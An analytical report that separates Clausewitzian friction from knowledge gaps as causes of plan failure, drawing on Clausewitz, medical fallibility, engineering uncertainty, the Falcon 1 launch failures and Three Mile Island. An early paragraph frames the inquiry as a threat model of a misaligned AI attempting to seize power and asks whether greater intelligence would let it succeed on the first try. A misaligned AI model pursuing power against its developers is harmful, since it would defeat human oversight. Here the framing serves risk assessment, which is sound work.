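# Clausewitzian friction and knowledge gaps as causes of plan failure

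## What Clausewitz meant by friction, and how it differs from missing knowledge

A plan can fail because the planner did not know something that would have changed the plan. It can also fail in execution even though the planner knew enough, as when a messenger gets lost or an axle breaks. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether a smarter planner would have succeeded.

The usual name for the difficulty of carrying out a plan is friction, a term from *On War*, the unfinished treatise by the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz that his widow published after he died in 1831. He meant more by the word than most people who borrow it, and part of what he meant was missing knowledge. Working out how much failure comes from friction and how much from missing knowledge therefore requires separating two things that Clausewitz kept together.

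Why plans fail matters for judging the danger from a *misaligned AI*, an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Suppose such a system tried to gain power. If plans to gain power fail mostly because the planner missed things a better thinker could work out, a more intelligent system would have much better odds of success, perhaps on its first attempt. If they fail mostly through breakdowns, slips and bad luck, extra intelligence would help less, and the early attempts might well fail where people could see them and act.

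### Real war and war on paper

Clausewitz was arguing with people who thought knowledge was enough. *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 2004) describes two of them. Henry Lloyd, who had held field commands in the Austrian army, believed that a general who mastered the data on terrain, marching times and supply could begin operations with mathematical precision. Dietrich von Bülow went further in 1804. He claimed that if lines drawn from each end of an army's base of operations to its target meet at ninety degrees or more, victory is about as certain as anyone could reasonably expect. On a view like that, generals lose because they calculate badly. The young Clausewitz objected in 1805 that Bülow's own historical examples included campaigns won from bases that failed the test and lost from bases that passed it.

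Clausewitz explains friction in Book I, chapter 7 of *On War*. "Everything is very simple in War," he wrote, "but the simplest thing is difficult." His first example is a traveller who expects, towards evening, to cover the last two stages of the day's journey, four or five leagues on the high road with post-horses, which were hired and changed at each station. This should be easy. But at the second-to-last station there are no horses, or very bad ones. The country ahead is hilly, the roads are bad and the night is dark, and after a great deal of trouble the traveller is glad to reach the next station and its miserable lodgings.

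Garard (2023), in *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*, retells the story with an airline passenger. The incoming plane is late, lands at a different gate, and then needs maintenance. None of these delays alone would have caused a cancellation, but together they push the crew past the limit on its working hours, so the airline cancels the flight.

An army also involves thousands of people. In theory, Clausewitz wrote, the battalion commander is responsible for carrying out the order, and discipline unites his men so that the battalion moves as one piece, like a beam turning on an iron pin. In practice the battalion is still made up of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause delay or disorder. Danger and physical exhaustion make this much worse. Friction occurs throughout an army, rather than at a few points as in a machine, and everywhere it meets chance, which produces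 incidents that nobody could have calculated. Clausewitz used weather for his examples. Fog keeps a battery from firing at the right moment and a report from reaching the general. Rain makes a battalion arrive late because it has to march for perhaps eight hours instead of three, and cavalry that should charge gets stuck in heavy ground.

He summed this up by comparing action in war to movement in a "resistant medium". A man up to his neck in water still knows how to walk, the most natural of movements, but cannot do it easily. Garard infers from this that friction is a condition rather than an object. It describes how one's own plans fare in that medium, so an adversary can make the medium thicker but cannot fire friction at anyone like a shell.

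### General friction takes in bad information

Clausewitz's examples do not all describe the same sort of trouble, though. A traveller with a decent map would have known about the hills. In a single sentence, fog both holds up the battery and prevents the army from discovering the enemy in time. Late in the chapter, Clausewitz compared each war to an unexplored sea, full of rocks that the general may suspect but has never seen and must steer around at night. He then added a contrary wind, by which he meant some great accident. The rocks are missing knowledge and the wind is bad luck, but he put both in one image and did not say which was responsible for a failure.

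Clausewitz did this on purpose. In chapter 6, on information, he wrote that many of the reports a commander receives contradict one another, even more are false, and most are doubtful. He called the difficulty of seeing things correctly "one of the greatest sources of friction in War". In chapter 8 he then grouped danger, bodily exertion, information and friction together as "general friction", so the word names both the whole and one of its four parts. The historian Peter Paret, whom Watts follows here, calls the part friction "in the narrow sense", meaning the hindrances that arise because an army consists of thousands of individuals.

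Clausewitz first used "friction" in the narrow sense. Watts traces his earliest known use of the term to a letter of 29 September 1806 to his future wife, Marie von Brühl, less than three weeks before Napoleon's army crushed the Prussians at Jena and Auerstädt. The Prussian army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, and Clausewitz complained that constant friction with other people's opinions was paralysing his teacher, Gerhard von Scharnhorst. His complaint was not about ignorance of the French. In a lecture of 1811 he named two sources of friction, chance events and the difficulties that keep people from executing a precise plan accurately. The list grew to eight only in an 1812 essay for the Prussian crown prince, which put insufficient knowledge of the enemy, rumours, and uncertainty about one's own strength and position first, and trouble with supplies seventh.

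The merger suited Clausewitz's purpose. He wanted one idea to cover everything that separates real war from war on paper, and that includes false reports as much as flooded roads. The difference between them matters only when someone asks what a better planner could have done. A more careful reader or one more scout might have exposed the false report, but no amount of thought would have dried the road.

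### The terms

Clausewitz's 1811 lecture comes closest to the sense of friction that suits this question. In this report, *friction* alone means chance, equipment breakdown, execution error and interacting small faults that keep a sound plan from working as written. *General friction* keeps Clausewitz's wider meaning, which includes poor information. A *knowledge gap* is a fact or causal relation that the planner lacked and that would have changed the plan. The last condition excludes the many things a planner doesn't know that make no difference to the plan, such as the colour of the traveller's horses.

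Knowledge gaps differ in what it takes to fill them. If the station's ledger shows that horses run out every week on the eve of market day, a traveller who has seen it but failed to draw the conclusion has a *gap closable by reasoning*, one that a better thinker could fill from what somebody has already recorded or measured. If the traveller doesn't know whether tonight's horses are lame, someone has to ride ahead and look, which makes it a *gap closable only by observation*. The phrase "a smarter planner" can therefore mislead, because intelligence fills the first kind of gap directly but helps with the second only by suggesting that somebody should go and check.

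One kind of friction is *execution error*, which means failing to carry out correctly a step one knows how to do, as when a coachman who knows the road takes the wrong fork in the dark. Another is *irreducible chance*, which is variation in outcomes that no planner could predict in time with any obtainable data, such as a stone turning under a hoof. The morning fog was chance to a general in 1806, whereas a modern staff would have a forecast, so the border between chance and ignorance moves as instruments improve. But it can move only so far, because every kind of forecast has a *prediction horizon*, the time beyond which it is no better than quoting the long-run average.

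Travellers protect themselves against trouble they cannot predict by leaving early or bringing a spare horse. This is *slack*, meaning spare units, time or resources held so that a plan survives unforeseen faults. Slack can fail when one event disables several parts at once, including the spares, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. For example, a passing cavalry regiment might requisition every horse on the road, including the traveller's spare.

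### Watts's eight sources, and then three

Barry Watts, a retired US Air Force officer and defence analyst, made the fullest attempt to break general friction down into its sources. He needed a list of them to find out whether better sensors and computer networks would eliminate friction from war, as some American officers were predicting in the 1990s. Clausewitz left two short lists that do not match, one ending with chance and the other with friction. Watts reconciled them and added sources from elsewhere in *On War*, for a total of eight. The table below sorts these sources using the terms just defined, but the sorting is not part of Watts's scheme.

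| Source in Watts's list | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Friction | Fear makes people botch steps they know how to perform |
| Physical exertion | Friction | Exhaustion has the same effect |
| Uncertain or imperfect information | Knowledge gap | A true report would have changed the plan |
| Resistance within one's own forces | Friction | Orders go astray and units arrive late |
| Chance events | Friction | Nobody could readily have foreseen them |
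| Physical and political limits on force | Mixed | A known limit belongs in the plan; an overlooked one is a knowledge gap |
| Unpredictable interaction with the enemy | Mixed | Spies can find the enemy's guns, but not a decision the enemy has yet to make |
| Ends and means that do not fit | Knowledge gap | The plan would fail even if everybody carried it out perfectly |

Several of these placings are arguable. Watts defines danger by its effect on clear thinking as well as on effective action, and a calmer general could reason his way to an obvious conclusion that fear keeps another from drawing. A smarter planner seems most likely to help with the last row. Watts's example is the American war in Vietnam, where neither search-and-destroy operations, with their fixation on body counts, nor the incremental bombing of the North suited the aim of building a South Vietnamese state that could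 defend itself. Flawless execution would not have rescued that strategy. It is less clear whether a better strategist could have seen this from the record in 1965, or whether it took the war to show it.

Watts later reduced the eight to three roots. The first is the physical and cognitive limits of human beings, which the stress of combat magnifies. The second is that the information a commander needs is spread across places, times and other people's minds, so some of it is always out of reach. The third is nonlinearity, which means that in some processes, differences too small to notice at the start can grow into large differences in the result. Watts no longer lists chance separately because he finds it in all three.

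The shorter list is more elegant but less useful for the question of the smarter planner. Human limits now cover both the exhausted gunner who fumbles a shell, which is friction, and the general who cannot hold enough in mind to see the flaw in a plan, which greater intelligence would fix. Dispersed information consists mostly of gaps that only observation can close. Nonlinearity is also mixed, since it can turn a small and perhaps measurable ignorance into something that looks like pure luck. Watts did not need these distinctions because he was asking whether general friction would persist. It will if any one of its roots survives every improvement in equipment, and he thought the presence of humans was enough to guarantee that.

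That argument only partly applies to a machine planner. Of the eight entries in the table, only the first two, fear of death and physical fatigue, are tied to human bodies. An AI system acting in the world would still have to work through people or against them.

An old objection to general friction is that it covers so much of war that it is a poor tool for analysing any of it. Watts reports that Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and had encouraged the study from the start, raised this objection again after reading the first full draft in 1995. Watts replies that Clausewitz grouped such different things together because he wanted a bridge between war in the abstract and war in reality. He adds that the concept can be divided if it is too broad, and offers his three roots as more precise tools, though he says it "remains to be seen" whether they will prove fruitful.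 The first point is a fair defence of Clausewitz, but the second concedes most of the objection. Analysts cannot use a term that covers both a misread report and a broken axle to judge whether better thinking would have helped.

The debate over military technology shows why it is a problem to treat missing knowledge and other kinds of friction as one thing. Admiral William Owens, the best-known of the technological optimists, argued that sensors and networks would lift the "fog of war" and so challenge the old dictums about friction. Fog here means missing knowledge, which sensors address directly. Watts himself found the Gulf War radar aircraft that tracked vehicles over large areas "truly breathtaking". But a commander who sees everything may still have no good move left, and his own units may still arrive late. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, concludes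 that newer sensors, networks and autonomous systems appear to reduce some aspects of friction while amplifying others, and may introduce new ones. This is roughly what one would expect if "friction" covers several different problems, only some of which can be reduced by better information.

### What eases friction, and why books cannot teach it

Clausewitz wrote that only habituation to war could reduce the general friction in an army. Habit strengthens the body in exertion, the mind in danger and the judgement against first impressions. He compared the experienced soldier to an eye that has adjusted to a dark room and can make out the furniture, while the novice sees only darkness. No general can give an army this habit on demand. Peacetime manoeuvres are a weak substitute, but they help a good deal if they include some causes of friction, because a soldier who has met a difficulty even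 once is already half familiar with it. Even hard marches train the mind more than the body, because a recruit who has never been so tired assumes that somebody must have blundered, and loses heart. Clausewitz also advised states long at peace to hire foreign officers with experience of war.

Commanders also have ways to counter friction. Clausewitz wrote that a powerful will overcomes it, though it crushes the military machine along with the obstacles. He put more trust in a practised judgement he called tact, which lets an experienced officer see without deliberating that something will not work. Garard adds method, the routines that let troops act quickly without fresh thought. These remedies all address friction on the commander's own side. The American fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd, in notes that Garard quotes from the margins of his copy of *On War*, asked why Clausewitz had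 not also considered increasing the enemy's friction. Watts largely accepts this criticism and holds that the difference between the two sides' friction affects the outcome more than the amount on either side.

Clausewitz said that friction "can never be learnt theoretically". One reason is that the circumstances that cause it are endless and petty, and nobody can describe them properly on paper. The other is that what the veteran acquires is a habit of judgement, which matters most in the mass of small decisions, because a general can at least consult others on the major ones. Clausewitz compared the theorist who has never been to war to a swimming master who has never been in the water and ends up teaching people to walk, which they already know how to do.

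Habituation reduces execution errors, since frightened and exhausted people perform practised steps more reliably. It also fills knowledge gaps that only observation can close, such as how a particular army behaves in the rain or which of its officers exaggerate. If Clausewitz was right, a brilliant planner with no practice would do badly at first, partly for lack of knowledge that no book contains.

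Still, Clausewitz overstated it. He also wrote that a general must know about friction so as not to expect a precision in results that friction makes impossible, and a reader can learn that much from the chapter. A staff officer with good records of past marches could learn that wet roads turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one and plan for eight, but he could not use the records to predict which battalion will be late tomorrow.

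This leaves more room for planning than Clausewitz's reputation suggests. Commentators have mostly dwelt on the chaotic side of *On War*, and there is a serious case that they have neglected a dominant theme, the planned construction of war. On this reading, the enemy's freedom to respond obliges the planner to predict the responses and build them into the plan. Friction makes any plan hard to carry out, and the commander needs genius mainly to see it through.

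Parts of the text fit this well. Clausewitz warned that even a man who has made his own plans will often think he was wrong once he sees things with his own eyes, and told him to hold firm because his first conviction will prove true in the end. The 1812 essay lists the tendency to abandon well-considered plans among the causes of friction. In both places the plan is sound and the danger is that the planner will drop it. Other passages suggest the opposite. In Book II, as Watts points out, Clausewitz insisted that the interaction of two opposing wills is unpredictable by its nature. The passages are consistent if he thought that a planner can foresee how an enemy will generally respond but not the particular response. Reading Clausewitz can't settle how far ahead a planner can foresee even the general response, because that is an empirical question.

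## How to tell a knowledge gap from friction in a single failure

Counting how often missing knowledge ruins plans requires deciding what went wrong in each case, and the people involved often disagree. After a rocket crashes, its owner may call it bad luck while a retired engineer says the industry knew about the problem forty years ago. Sometimes both are right, because they are answering slightly different questions. Philosophers of medicine and engineers who study risk have each tried to distinguish what a planner could have known from what nobody could have known.

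### Ignorance, ineptitude and necessary fallibility

*Toward a theory of medical fallibility* (1975), by the philosophers Gorovitz and MacIntyre, begins with scientists' usual view that their mistakes have only two explanations. Either science has not yet discovered the relevant truth, which is ignorance, or the scientist was too careless, impatient or ambitious to respect what science had discovered, which is ineptitude. Doctors inherited this view. On this view, if a drug badly harms a patient, either pharmacology had not advanced far enough or the doctor failed to act on the best knowledge available. A surgeon's clumsiness is likewise either a limit of surgery or a failure to learn and use existing skills.

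Gorovitz and MacIntyre argued that the list is complete only if all scientific knowledge concerns general laws and properties. In that case, we predict what a thing will do by identifying its properties and applying the laws. A prediction can fail only because a law or property was missing or because we drew the conclusion carelessly. This works for ice cubes because they are alike in every respect that interests us, and any of them will melt when heated.

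Physical laws govern hurricanes too, but no two hurricanes are quite alike, and each one interacts constantly with surroundings that nobody controls. Melting icebergs, changes in deep-water temperature and flocks of migrating birds may all affect it. A forecaster who knew every law of nature would therefore still not know in advance which ones would matter. To understand one hurricane perfectly, the forecaster would also have to understand the polar ice cap and the Gulf Stream perfectly. These interact with their own surroundings, including the hurricane, so the forecaster would need a complete description of the world.

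Gorovitz and MacIntyre argued that patients are like hurricanes. For example, they said smallpox vaccination had dangerous effects in one person in 1,200. Something must distinguish these people from the rest, but doctors did not know what. A doctor could say only that vaccinated people come to no harm "characteristically and for the most part", and an occasional death does not refute that. So a doctor using the best possible judgement will sometimes injure somebody. Gorovitz and MacIntyre called this "necessary fallibility" and counted it as a source of error separate from ignorance and ineptitude. They insisted that it does not come from the limits of human intellect, and that even an "Olympian" physician who knew every general principle of medicine would be far from infallible.

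If they were right about that, some failures would survive any increase in a planner's intelligence.

### Whether necessary fallibility is just ignorance

An obvious objection is that forecasters have always needed to know the initial conditions as well as the laws, so saying that hurricanes surprise us because of their histories only means that we don't know enough about their initial conditions. Gorovitz and MacIntyre anticipated this and replied that the vocabulary of laws and initial conditions suits only a controlled environment, or a natural one very like it, in which a process can run its course isolated from its past and its surroundings. But they also described what the forecaster lacks as "ignorance of the contingencies of the environmental context". So by their own account it is a kind of ignorance, and it differs from other kinds in how much it would take to remove it.

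The argument from omniscience also proves too much. Predicting exactly how the puddle from an ice cube in an oven will spread would require knowing a great deal about the oven, but we only want to know whether the ice will melt. A doctor likewise needs only the facts that would change the treatment, not a perfect forecast of the patient's future. Peña-Guzmán and Reynolds, in *Medical Error and Epistemic Injustice*, quote an example from a 2009 paper by Aronson. It is general knowledge that penicillin can cause allergic reactions, specific knowledge that this patient is allergic to it, and expert knowledge that the drug co-fluampicil contains penicillin. This allergy is as particular a fact as any about a hurricane, but the doctor can often learn it by asking.

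Necessary fallibility therefore seems to cover two situations. If a question or a blood test would have revealed what was peculiar about the patient, the doctor had a gap that only observation could close. If no available test would have shown it in time, the injury was due to irreducible chance. Gorovitz and MacIntyre wanted doctors to study each patient individually over time, and they added that the inquiry can itself do damage. But they did not separate the injuries that such study would prevent from those it would not. A new blood test could also turn what was irreducible chance into a gap that a doctor can close, much as forecasts did with the general's fog.

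Bayles and Caplan (1978) replied to the theory in *Medical Fallibility and Malpractice*, as did Minogue (1982) in *Error, Malpractice, and the Problem of Universals*. Minogue objected that the theory makes some medical error a necessary consequence of inductive reasoning, and that this has counterintuitive results. For example, if induction guarantees some errors, a hospital could attribute any bad outcome to necessary fallibility without showing that nothing would have prevented it.

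Minogue's own theory starts from the fact that medical concepts have borderline cases, even under the best circumstances. This is a real problem but a different one, because two doctors might agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the patient has the disease. An investigator would then have no missing fact to find.

My verdict would be that necessary fallibility is ignorance, but of a kind worth keeping apart, because no textbook cures it.

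Gorovitz and MacIntyre said that how much error of this kind a field suffers is an empirical question. Answering it requires records, and they complained that doctors rarely kept systematic records of their mistakes. British horse-racing correspondents were the only profession they knew of that published all their predictions, both successful and failed.

### Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty

Engineers who estimate the risk of earthquakes or structural collapse distinguish *epistemic* from *aleatory* uncertainty. Further study can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from incomplete knowledge, but not aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the phenomenon. The same uncertainty can be given either label, so the two terms are not equivalent to knowledge gaps and chance.

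The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, part of a review of methods for estimating earthquake hazard, gives an example. One analyst might model earthquakes in the eastern United States as random events with the same average rate throughout a region. Another might model individual faults, whose number, location and state of stress nobody knows. Far more of the uncertainty in the second model is epistemic, because the model includes many more unknown facts. But the second analyst is no more ignorant than the first, and their estimates of the average hazard are about the same.

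In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller does not. The label therefore describes the modeller's prospects of reducing the uncertainty as much as it describes the world. They still consider the distinction useful, partly because it shows where more study might help.

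They also warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who mislabels the uncertainty may miss this dependence. Suppose each of two nuts has one chance in 100 of cracking. If they crack independently, both will crack one time in 10,000. But suppose the one in 100 comes from an engineer's doubt about whether the alloy can stand the climate. Then either both nuts crack or neither does, so both crack one time in 100 and a spare nut gives no protection.

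The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty matters in practice when a planner can get more information. Before a coin is flipped, the uncertainty is aleatory. Once the coin has landed but nobody has seen it, the uncertainty is epistemic. The National Academies panel points out that a rational person should bet the same way in both cases. That is true of a bettor who cannot look, but a planner who can look is much better off after the flip. Even before the flip, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes, somebody who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. This helps a planner only if someone can get that information before the coin lands.

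This suggests a standard that does not depend on the planner's model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates uncertainty that is irreducible relative to a chosen model from uncertainty built into the underlying theory. What counts as irreducible chance for a planner lies between the two. It includes coin tosses, which physics could in principle predict, but excludes anything the planner missed only because the model was crude.

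The kind of data the planner collects also matters. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. Someone flips a fair coin and hides the result. At location A, every observation is a new, unrelated flip. At location B, every observation shows the hidden result. A forecaster who has sampled only at A and must predict the next observation at B is missing exactly one bit of information. A million more observations at A would not supply that bit, but a single observation at B would.

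Mixed data helps only if enough of it comes from B. If a fraction *p* of observations comes from B, the expected uncertainty left after *n* observations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ bits. If one observation in 1,000 comes from B, about 90 percent of the uncertainty remains on average after 100 observations, so a planner can run many tests and still learn little about what will go wrong.

### Five questions to ask of a failure

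To test a single failure, an investigator first states the fact that would have changed the plan if the planners had known it in time. The investigator then works through the questions below in order and stops at the first yes.

| Question | Verdict if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Did the people carrying out the plan know the fact but fail to act on it? | Execution error, unless they chose to take the risk |
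| Did anyone else know it? | Gap closable by reasoning, if the planners could have found the record |
| Could someone have worked it out from existing data? | Gap closable by reasoning |
| Would a feasible test or measurement have revealed it in time? | Gap closable only by observation |
| Could nothing have revealed it in time? | Irreducible chance |

The exception in the top row matters because people often take known risks deliberately. Gorovitz and MacIntyre likewise did not count a drug's side effects as errors when the doctor had foreseen and accepted them. Failures to apply existing knowledge may still be very common. MDDUS, a British medical defence organisation, attributes the vast majority of the claims it manages to them. But that description covers both knowledge gaps, as when a doctor never learned that co-fluampicil contains penicillin, and execution errors, as when a doctor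 knew this but picked up the wrong box.

The verdict can change depending on whose knowledge the investigator counts, how broadly they state the missing fact, and when they decide it became too late to change the plan. These choices especially affect verdicts on equipment breakdowns. A broken part is friction if the plan was otherwise sound, but not if the plan called for the wrong part.

The first three flights of Falcon 1, a small two-stage rocket, make good test cases. SpaceX, then a young company, built the rocket and launched it from Omelek Island in the Pacific. All three flights failed to reach orbit, each for a different reason, and the company explained the causes publicly at the time.

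### 2006: the corroded nut

The first Falcon 1 caught fire shortly after it cleared the pad on 24 March 2006. Within days Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said human error was probably to blame. The company suspected that technicians working on the rocket the day before the launch had loosened a small pipe fitting and forgotten to tighten it, which would have been a plain execution error.

In July the review board concluded instead that an aluminium nut holding the fitting in place had cracked because of corrosion beneath its surface, invisible to the naked eye, as Berger reported in *Falcon 1 Failure Traced to a Busted Nut* (2006). Kerosene leaked onto the engine and caught fire at ignition. The fire caused a loss of pneumatic pressure, which closed the propellant valves and stopped the engine 34 seconds after ignition. Two pieces of evidence cleared the technicians: the nut was intact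 when inspected the day before, and its lock wire was still attached when searchers recovered it. Musk now called the failure "a stroke of unbelievably bad luck".

Musk's description is reasonable if the missing fact is that this particular nut was about to crack. Nobody knew that, and nobody could have picked it out from the other nuts by thought alone. But the failure may not have been pure chance. An instrument that detects flaws below the surface might have found the corrosion, and since fuel was leaking before the engine ignited, a sensor might have caught the leak. SpaceX's planned changes included better monitoring of the vehicle's condition.

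If the missing fact is instead that aluminium nuts were a poor choice for this rocket on this island, the verdict changes to a knowledge gap that reasoning could have closed. Omelek is hot and humid. The rocket had stood outside through a series of countdowns, and its hangar had gone without climate control for about three months. The nut also touched a stainless steel fitting, and contact between those two metals can cause corrosion. An engineer could have worked out the risk from ordinary knowledge of metals. Knowing it would surely have changed the plan, since SpaceX afterwards switched to stainless steel nuts, which cost less than the five-dollar aluminium ones.

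The broader reading seems better for judging what a smarter planner would have done, but it is not certain, because investigators were still unsure why the nut had cracked. Musk thought a scratch in its protective coating might have allowed the corrosion, which would make the failure partly bad luck.

The early Atlas missile is a weak precedent for Falcon 1. The Space Review's *All things old are new again* reports that Atlas engineers replaced aluminium tubing with stainless steel some fifty years before SpaceX did, but the Atlas tubing had melted in the engine's exhaust. An engineer who knew that story might have chosen steel for Falcon 1, but would have learned nothing about corrosion from it.

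### 2007: the sloshing propellant

The second flight, in March 2007, got much further. The first stage bumped the second stage's engine nozzle as the two separated, and the second stage then turned hard to get back on course. According to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX lays out its to-do list before next Falcon 1 launch*, the turn set the liquid oxygen sloshing in its tank, and the stage began to roll. As the roll grew faster, it flung propellant away from the engine's intakes, and the engine shut down 91 seconds early. The rocket had reached about 70 percent of the speed it needed.

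*All things old are new again* treats propellant slosh as an old lesson that nobody had passed on. In the late 1950s an Air Force representative asked the manager of the Jupiter missile programme whether he had thought about slosh. The manager replied that Jupiter did not have slosh, and the next missile tumbled out of control because of it.

But SpaceX had simulated slosh before the flight and concluded that the control system would damp it out, according to NASASpaceflight's *Falcon I flight* (2007). The simulations did not include a knock at stage separation. Musk said that in flight the slosh coupled with the engine's steering system, so the oscillation kept growing. SpaceX therefore didn't know that a knock followed by a hard turn could start a slosh that the controls would make worse.

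Engineers could probably have found this without new measurements by adding a bump to the simulation. Running the existing simulation more times would not have helped. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes this kind of uncertainty as "structurally invisible to within-frame analysis", meaning that varying a model's inputs cannot reveal what the model leaves out. SpaceX could also have fixed the problem. In *SpaceX Declares Falcon 1 Rocket Operational Despite Less than Perfect Test*, Musk says that either baffles in the tank or a change to the control logic would have been enough. The Atlas-Centaur flew without baffles, so past practice did not show whether SpaceX needed them.

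Asking why the second stage could not survive a bump therefore points to a knowledge gap that reasoning could have closed. We can also fairly call the failure friction if we want to explain why the stage lost control that day, because two faults interacted and the simulations suggested that the rocket would have coped with ordinary slosh. Both answers are correct, but the first is more useful to a designer, who can build a rocket to tolerate the bumps that can't be prevented.

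Hindsight makes the designer's job look easier than it was. SpaceX (2007) identified eight anomalies in the flight data and found that only the loss of control had kept the rocket from orbit. The others included faulty software that produced the wrong fuel mixture and an explosive bolt that did not fire, though its backup did. Before the launch, nobody knew that these eight problems would occur or which one would be fatal. A planner who could work out the effect of the bump would also have had to decide that bumps deserved attention before many other possible faults.

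### 2008: the thrust that the test stand hid

On the third flight, in August 2008, the first stage hit the second again, this time from behind. SpaceX had introduced a new version of its Merlin engine, which circulated fuel through channels in its walls to keep them cool. After shutdown, fuel left in the channels combined with leftover oxygen to produce a little thrust. SpaceX knew that thrust would take time to die away and had allowed for it, but *Collision between rocket stages doomed Falcon 1* (Clark, 2008) reports that some remained after one and a half seconds, just enough to overcome the devices that pushed the stages apart. The second stage's engine then ignited while it was still inside the structure joining the stages.

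The company had fired the engine on the ground, but the stand could not show the problem clearly. Energy Daily's *Falcon 1 Flight 3 Mission Summary* (2008) reports that the leftover gas produced a pressure of only about 10 pounds per square inch in the engine chamber, while the air around the test stand in Texas was at 14.5. The thrust barely registered there, but in a vacuum, with no air pressing back, it was enough to make the mission fail. This is close to Young's example, with Texas as location A and space as location B, though the Texas tests gave a faint signal rather than none. Even so, another hundred firings on that stand would have revealed little more.

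If the missing fact is how long the thrust would last in a vacuum, SpaceX had a knowledge gap that it could close only by observation, which meant firing the engine in a vacuum chamber or flying it.

A longer wait before separation would have been enough, though, even without that number. Musk said that one extra second would have prevented the collision. In The Space Review's *Looking (far) ahead*, Gwynne Shotwell, then a SpaceX vice president, agreed that the thrust was hard to measure on the ground, but said that the timing mattered more and that the company should have allowed a little longer. A planner who only suspected that the thrust might last longer than expected could have added a few seconds.

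Earlier flights gave good reasons to suspect it. *All things old are new again* describes how, in the mid-1960s, an Atlas missile released a dummy warhead and then overtook it because propellant trapped in an engine cooled in the same way boiled out and kept producing thrust. Around the same time, a Thor missile hit and destroyed its own payload for the same reason. If "anyone" includes the engineers on those programmes, somebody had known this for about forty years.

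It is less clear whether SpaceX could have found the lesson. The same article argues that nobody wrote such lessons down and that they were being lost as the people who had learned them died. If so, reading would not have closed the gap, and SpaceX would have had to ask the right retired engineer. The company did sometimes learn from others' failures. The article attributes SpaceX's use of the rocket's own fuel in the hydraulic system to the first flight of the Delta 3, which ran out of hydraulic fluid and lost control.

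Chance is the only explanation that does not fit, although Clark quotes Musk as speaking of the company's "bad luck". Musk called the fault a design error, and the same engine with the same timing would probably have caused the same collision on the next flight. Even without remembering the Atlas, an engineer who knew that the new engine held fuel after shutdown, and that a test in open air would hide a small thrust, had enough information to wait a few seconds longer.

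## How small faults add up, and what spare capacity can do about them

SpaceX counted eight anomalies in the second flight of Falcon 1, and only one of them kept the rocket from reaching orbit. Long undertakings often go like that. Several small things go wrong, people or backup parts compensate for most of them, and the result depends on whether one still causes a failure.

### Multiplying the steps

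Suppose a plan has *n* steps and fails if any step fails. Its chance of success is the chance that step one works, times the chance that step two works given that step one did, and so on. If the steps are independent and each works with probability *p*, the plan's chance of success is *p*ⁿ.

| Chance that each step works | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
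| 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Someone who gets 99 steps in 100 right will complete a 100-step plan only a little more than a third of the time, even if everyone involved knows all they need to.

Halving the error rate per step, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, raises the 100-step plan's chance of success from 37 percent to 61 percent. Keeping the old error rate and cutting the plan to 50 steps has about the same effect. Either change raises the success rate to roughly its square root, so a 25 percent chance becomes 50 percent, but a 1 percent chance becomes only 10 percent. A planner who can't reduce the error rate may still gain as much by finding a route with fewer steps.

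The formula underestimates a plan's chance of success when failures cluster. If everything goes wrong on one day in 100 and nothing goes wrong on the other 99, each step still fails 1 percent of the time, but a 100-step plan carried out in a single day works 99 percent of the time.

The estimate is also too pessimistic when people can notice and fix mistakes. Suppose somebody checks each step, catches nine errors in ten, and has one chance to redo the step with the usual 1 percent risk of botching it. The error rate then falls to about 0.11 percent per step, and the 100-step plan succeeds about 90 percent of the time instead of 37 percent. Clausewitz's remedy, habituation, reduces how often people make errors, whereas checking reduces the share of errors that do harm. But checking works only if people can detect the error before later steps depend on it and still have time to undo it. Technicians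 can replace a cracked nut on the launch pad but not in flight. Checking also fails when the checker shares the worker's blind spot and so misses the errors that matter.

On the other hand, *p*ⁿ can be much too cheerful about a machine with many backups if one fault can disable or disguise another.

### Three Mile Island, fault by fault

The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that systems with two properties are bound to have accidents of this kind. Their interactions are *complex*, meaning that faults in separate parts can combine in ways that no designer anticipated and no operator quickly understands. Their parts are also *tightly coupled*, with little time, slack or chance of substitution, so trouble spreads before anyone can stop it.

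A dam is tightly coupled but simple. When it breaks, everyone can see what is happening, but nobody can prevent what follows. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Part of the difficulty is that a system of 100 parts contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, far more than engineers can test.

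Perrow's theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, probably because a little water had leaked into an air line that controlled some valves. The generators needed this water to carry heat away from the reactor. Emergency pumps started at once, but closed valves blocked the flow. A *Book Review* of Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents* recounts that a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have alerted the operators, and that they did not discover the problem for eight minutes.

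Meanwhile the pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened and the control rods dropped to stop the chain reaction, both as designed. Then the valve stuck open. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light on the control panel showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, so the operators believed it had closed.

Cooling water was now escaping and the pressure was falling. Steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water into the pressurizer, a tank whose level the operators used to judge how full the system was. The level rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned in training not to let the system fill completely, so they cut the emergency injection of water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They did not stop the leak for 2 hours and 22 minutes, by which time a third of the coolant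 had gone. Perrow says over half the core melted. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small release of radioactivity had no detectable health effects.

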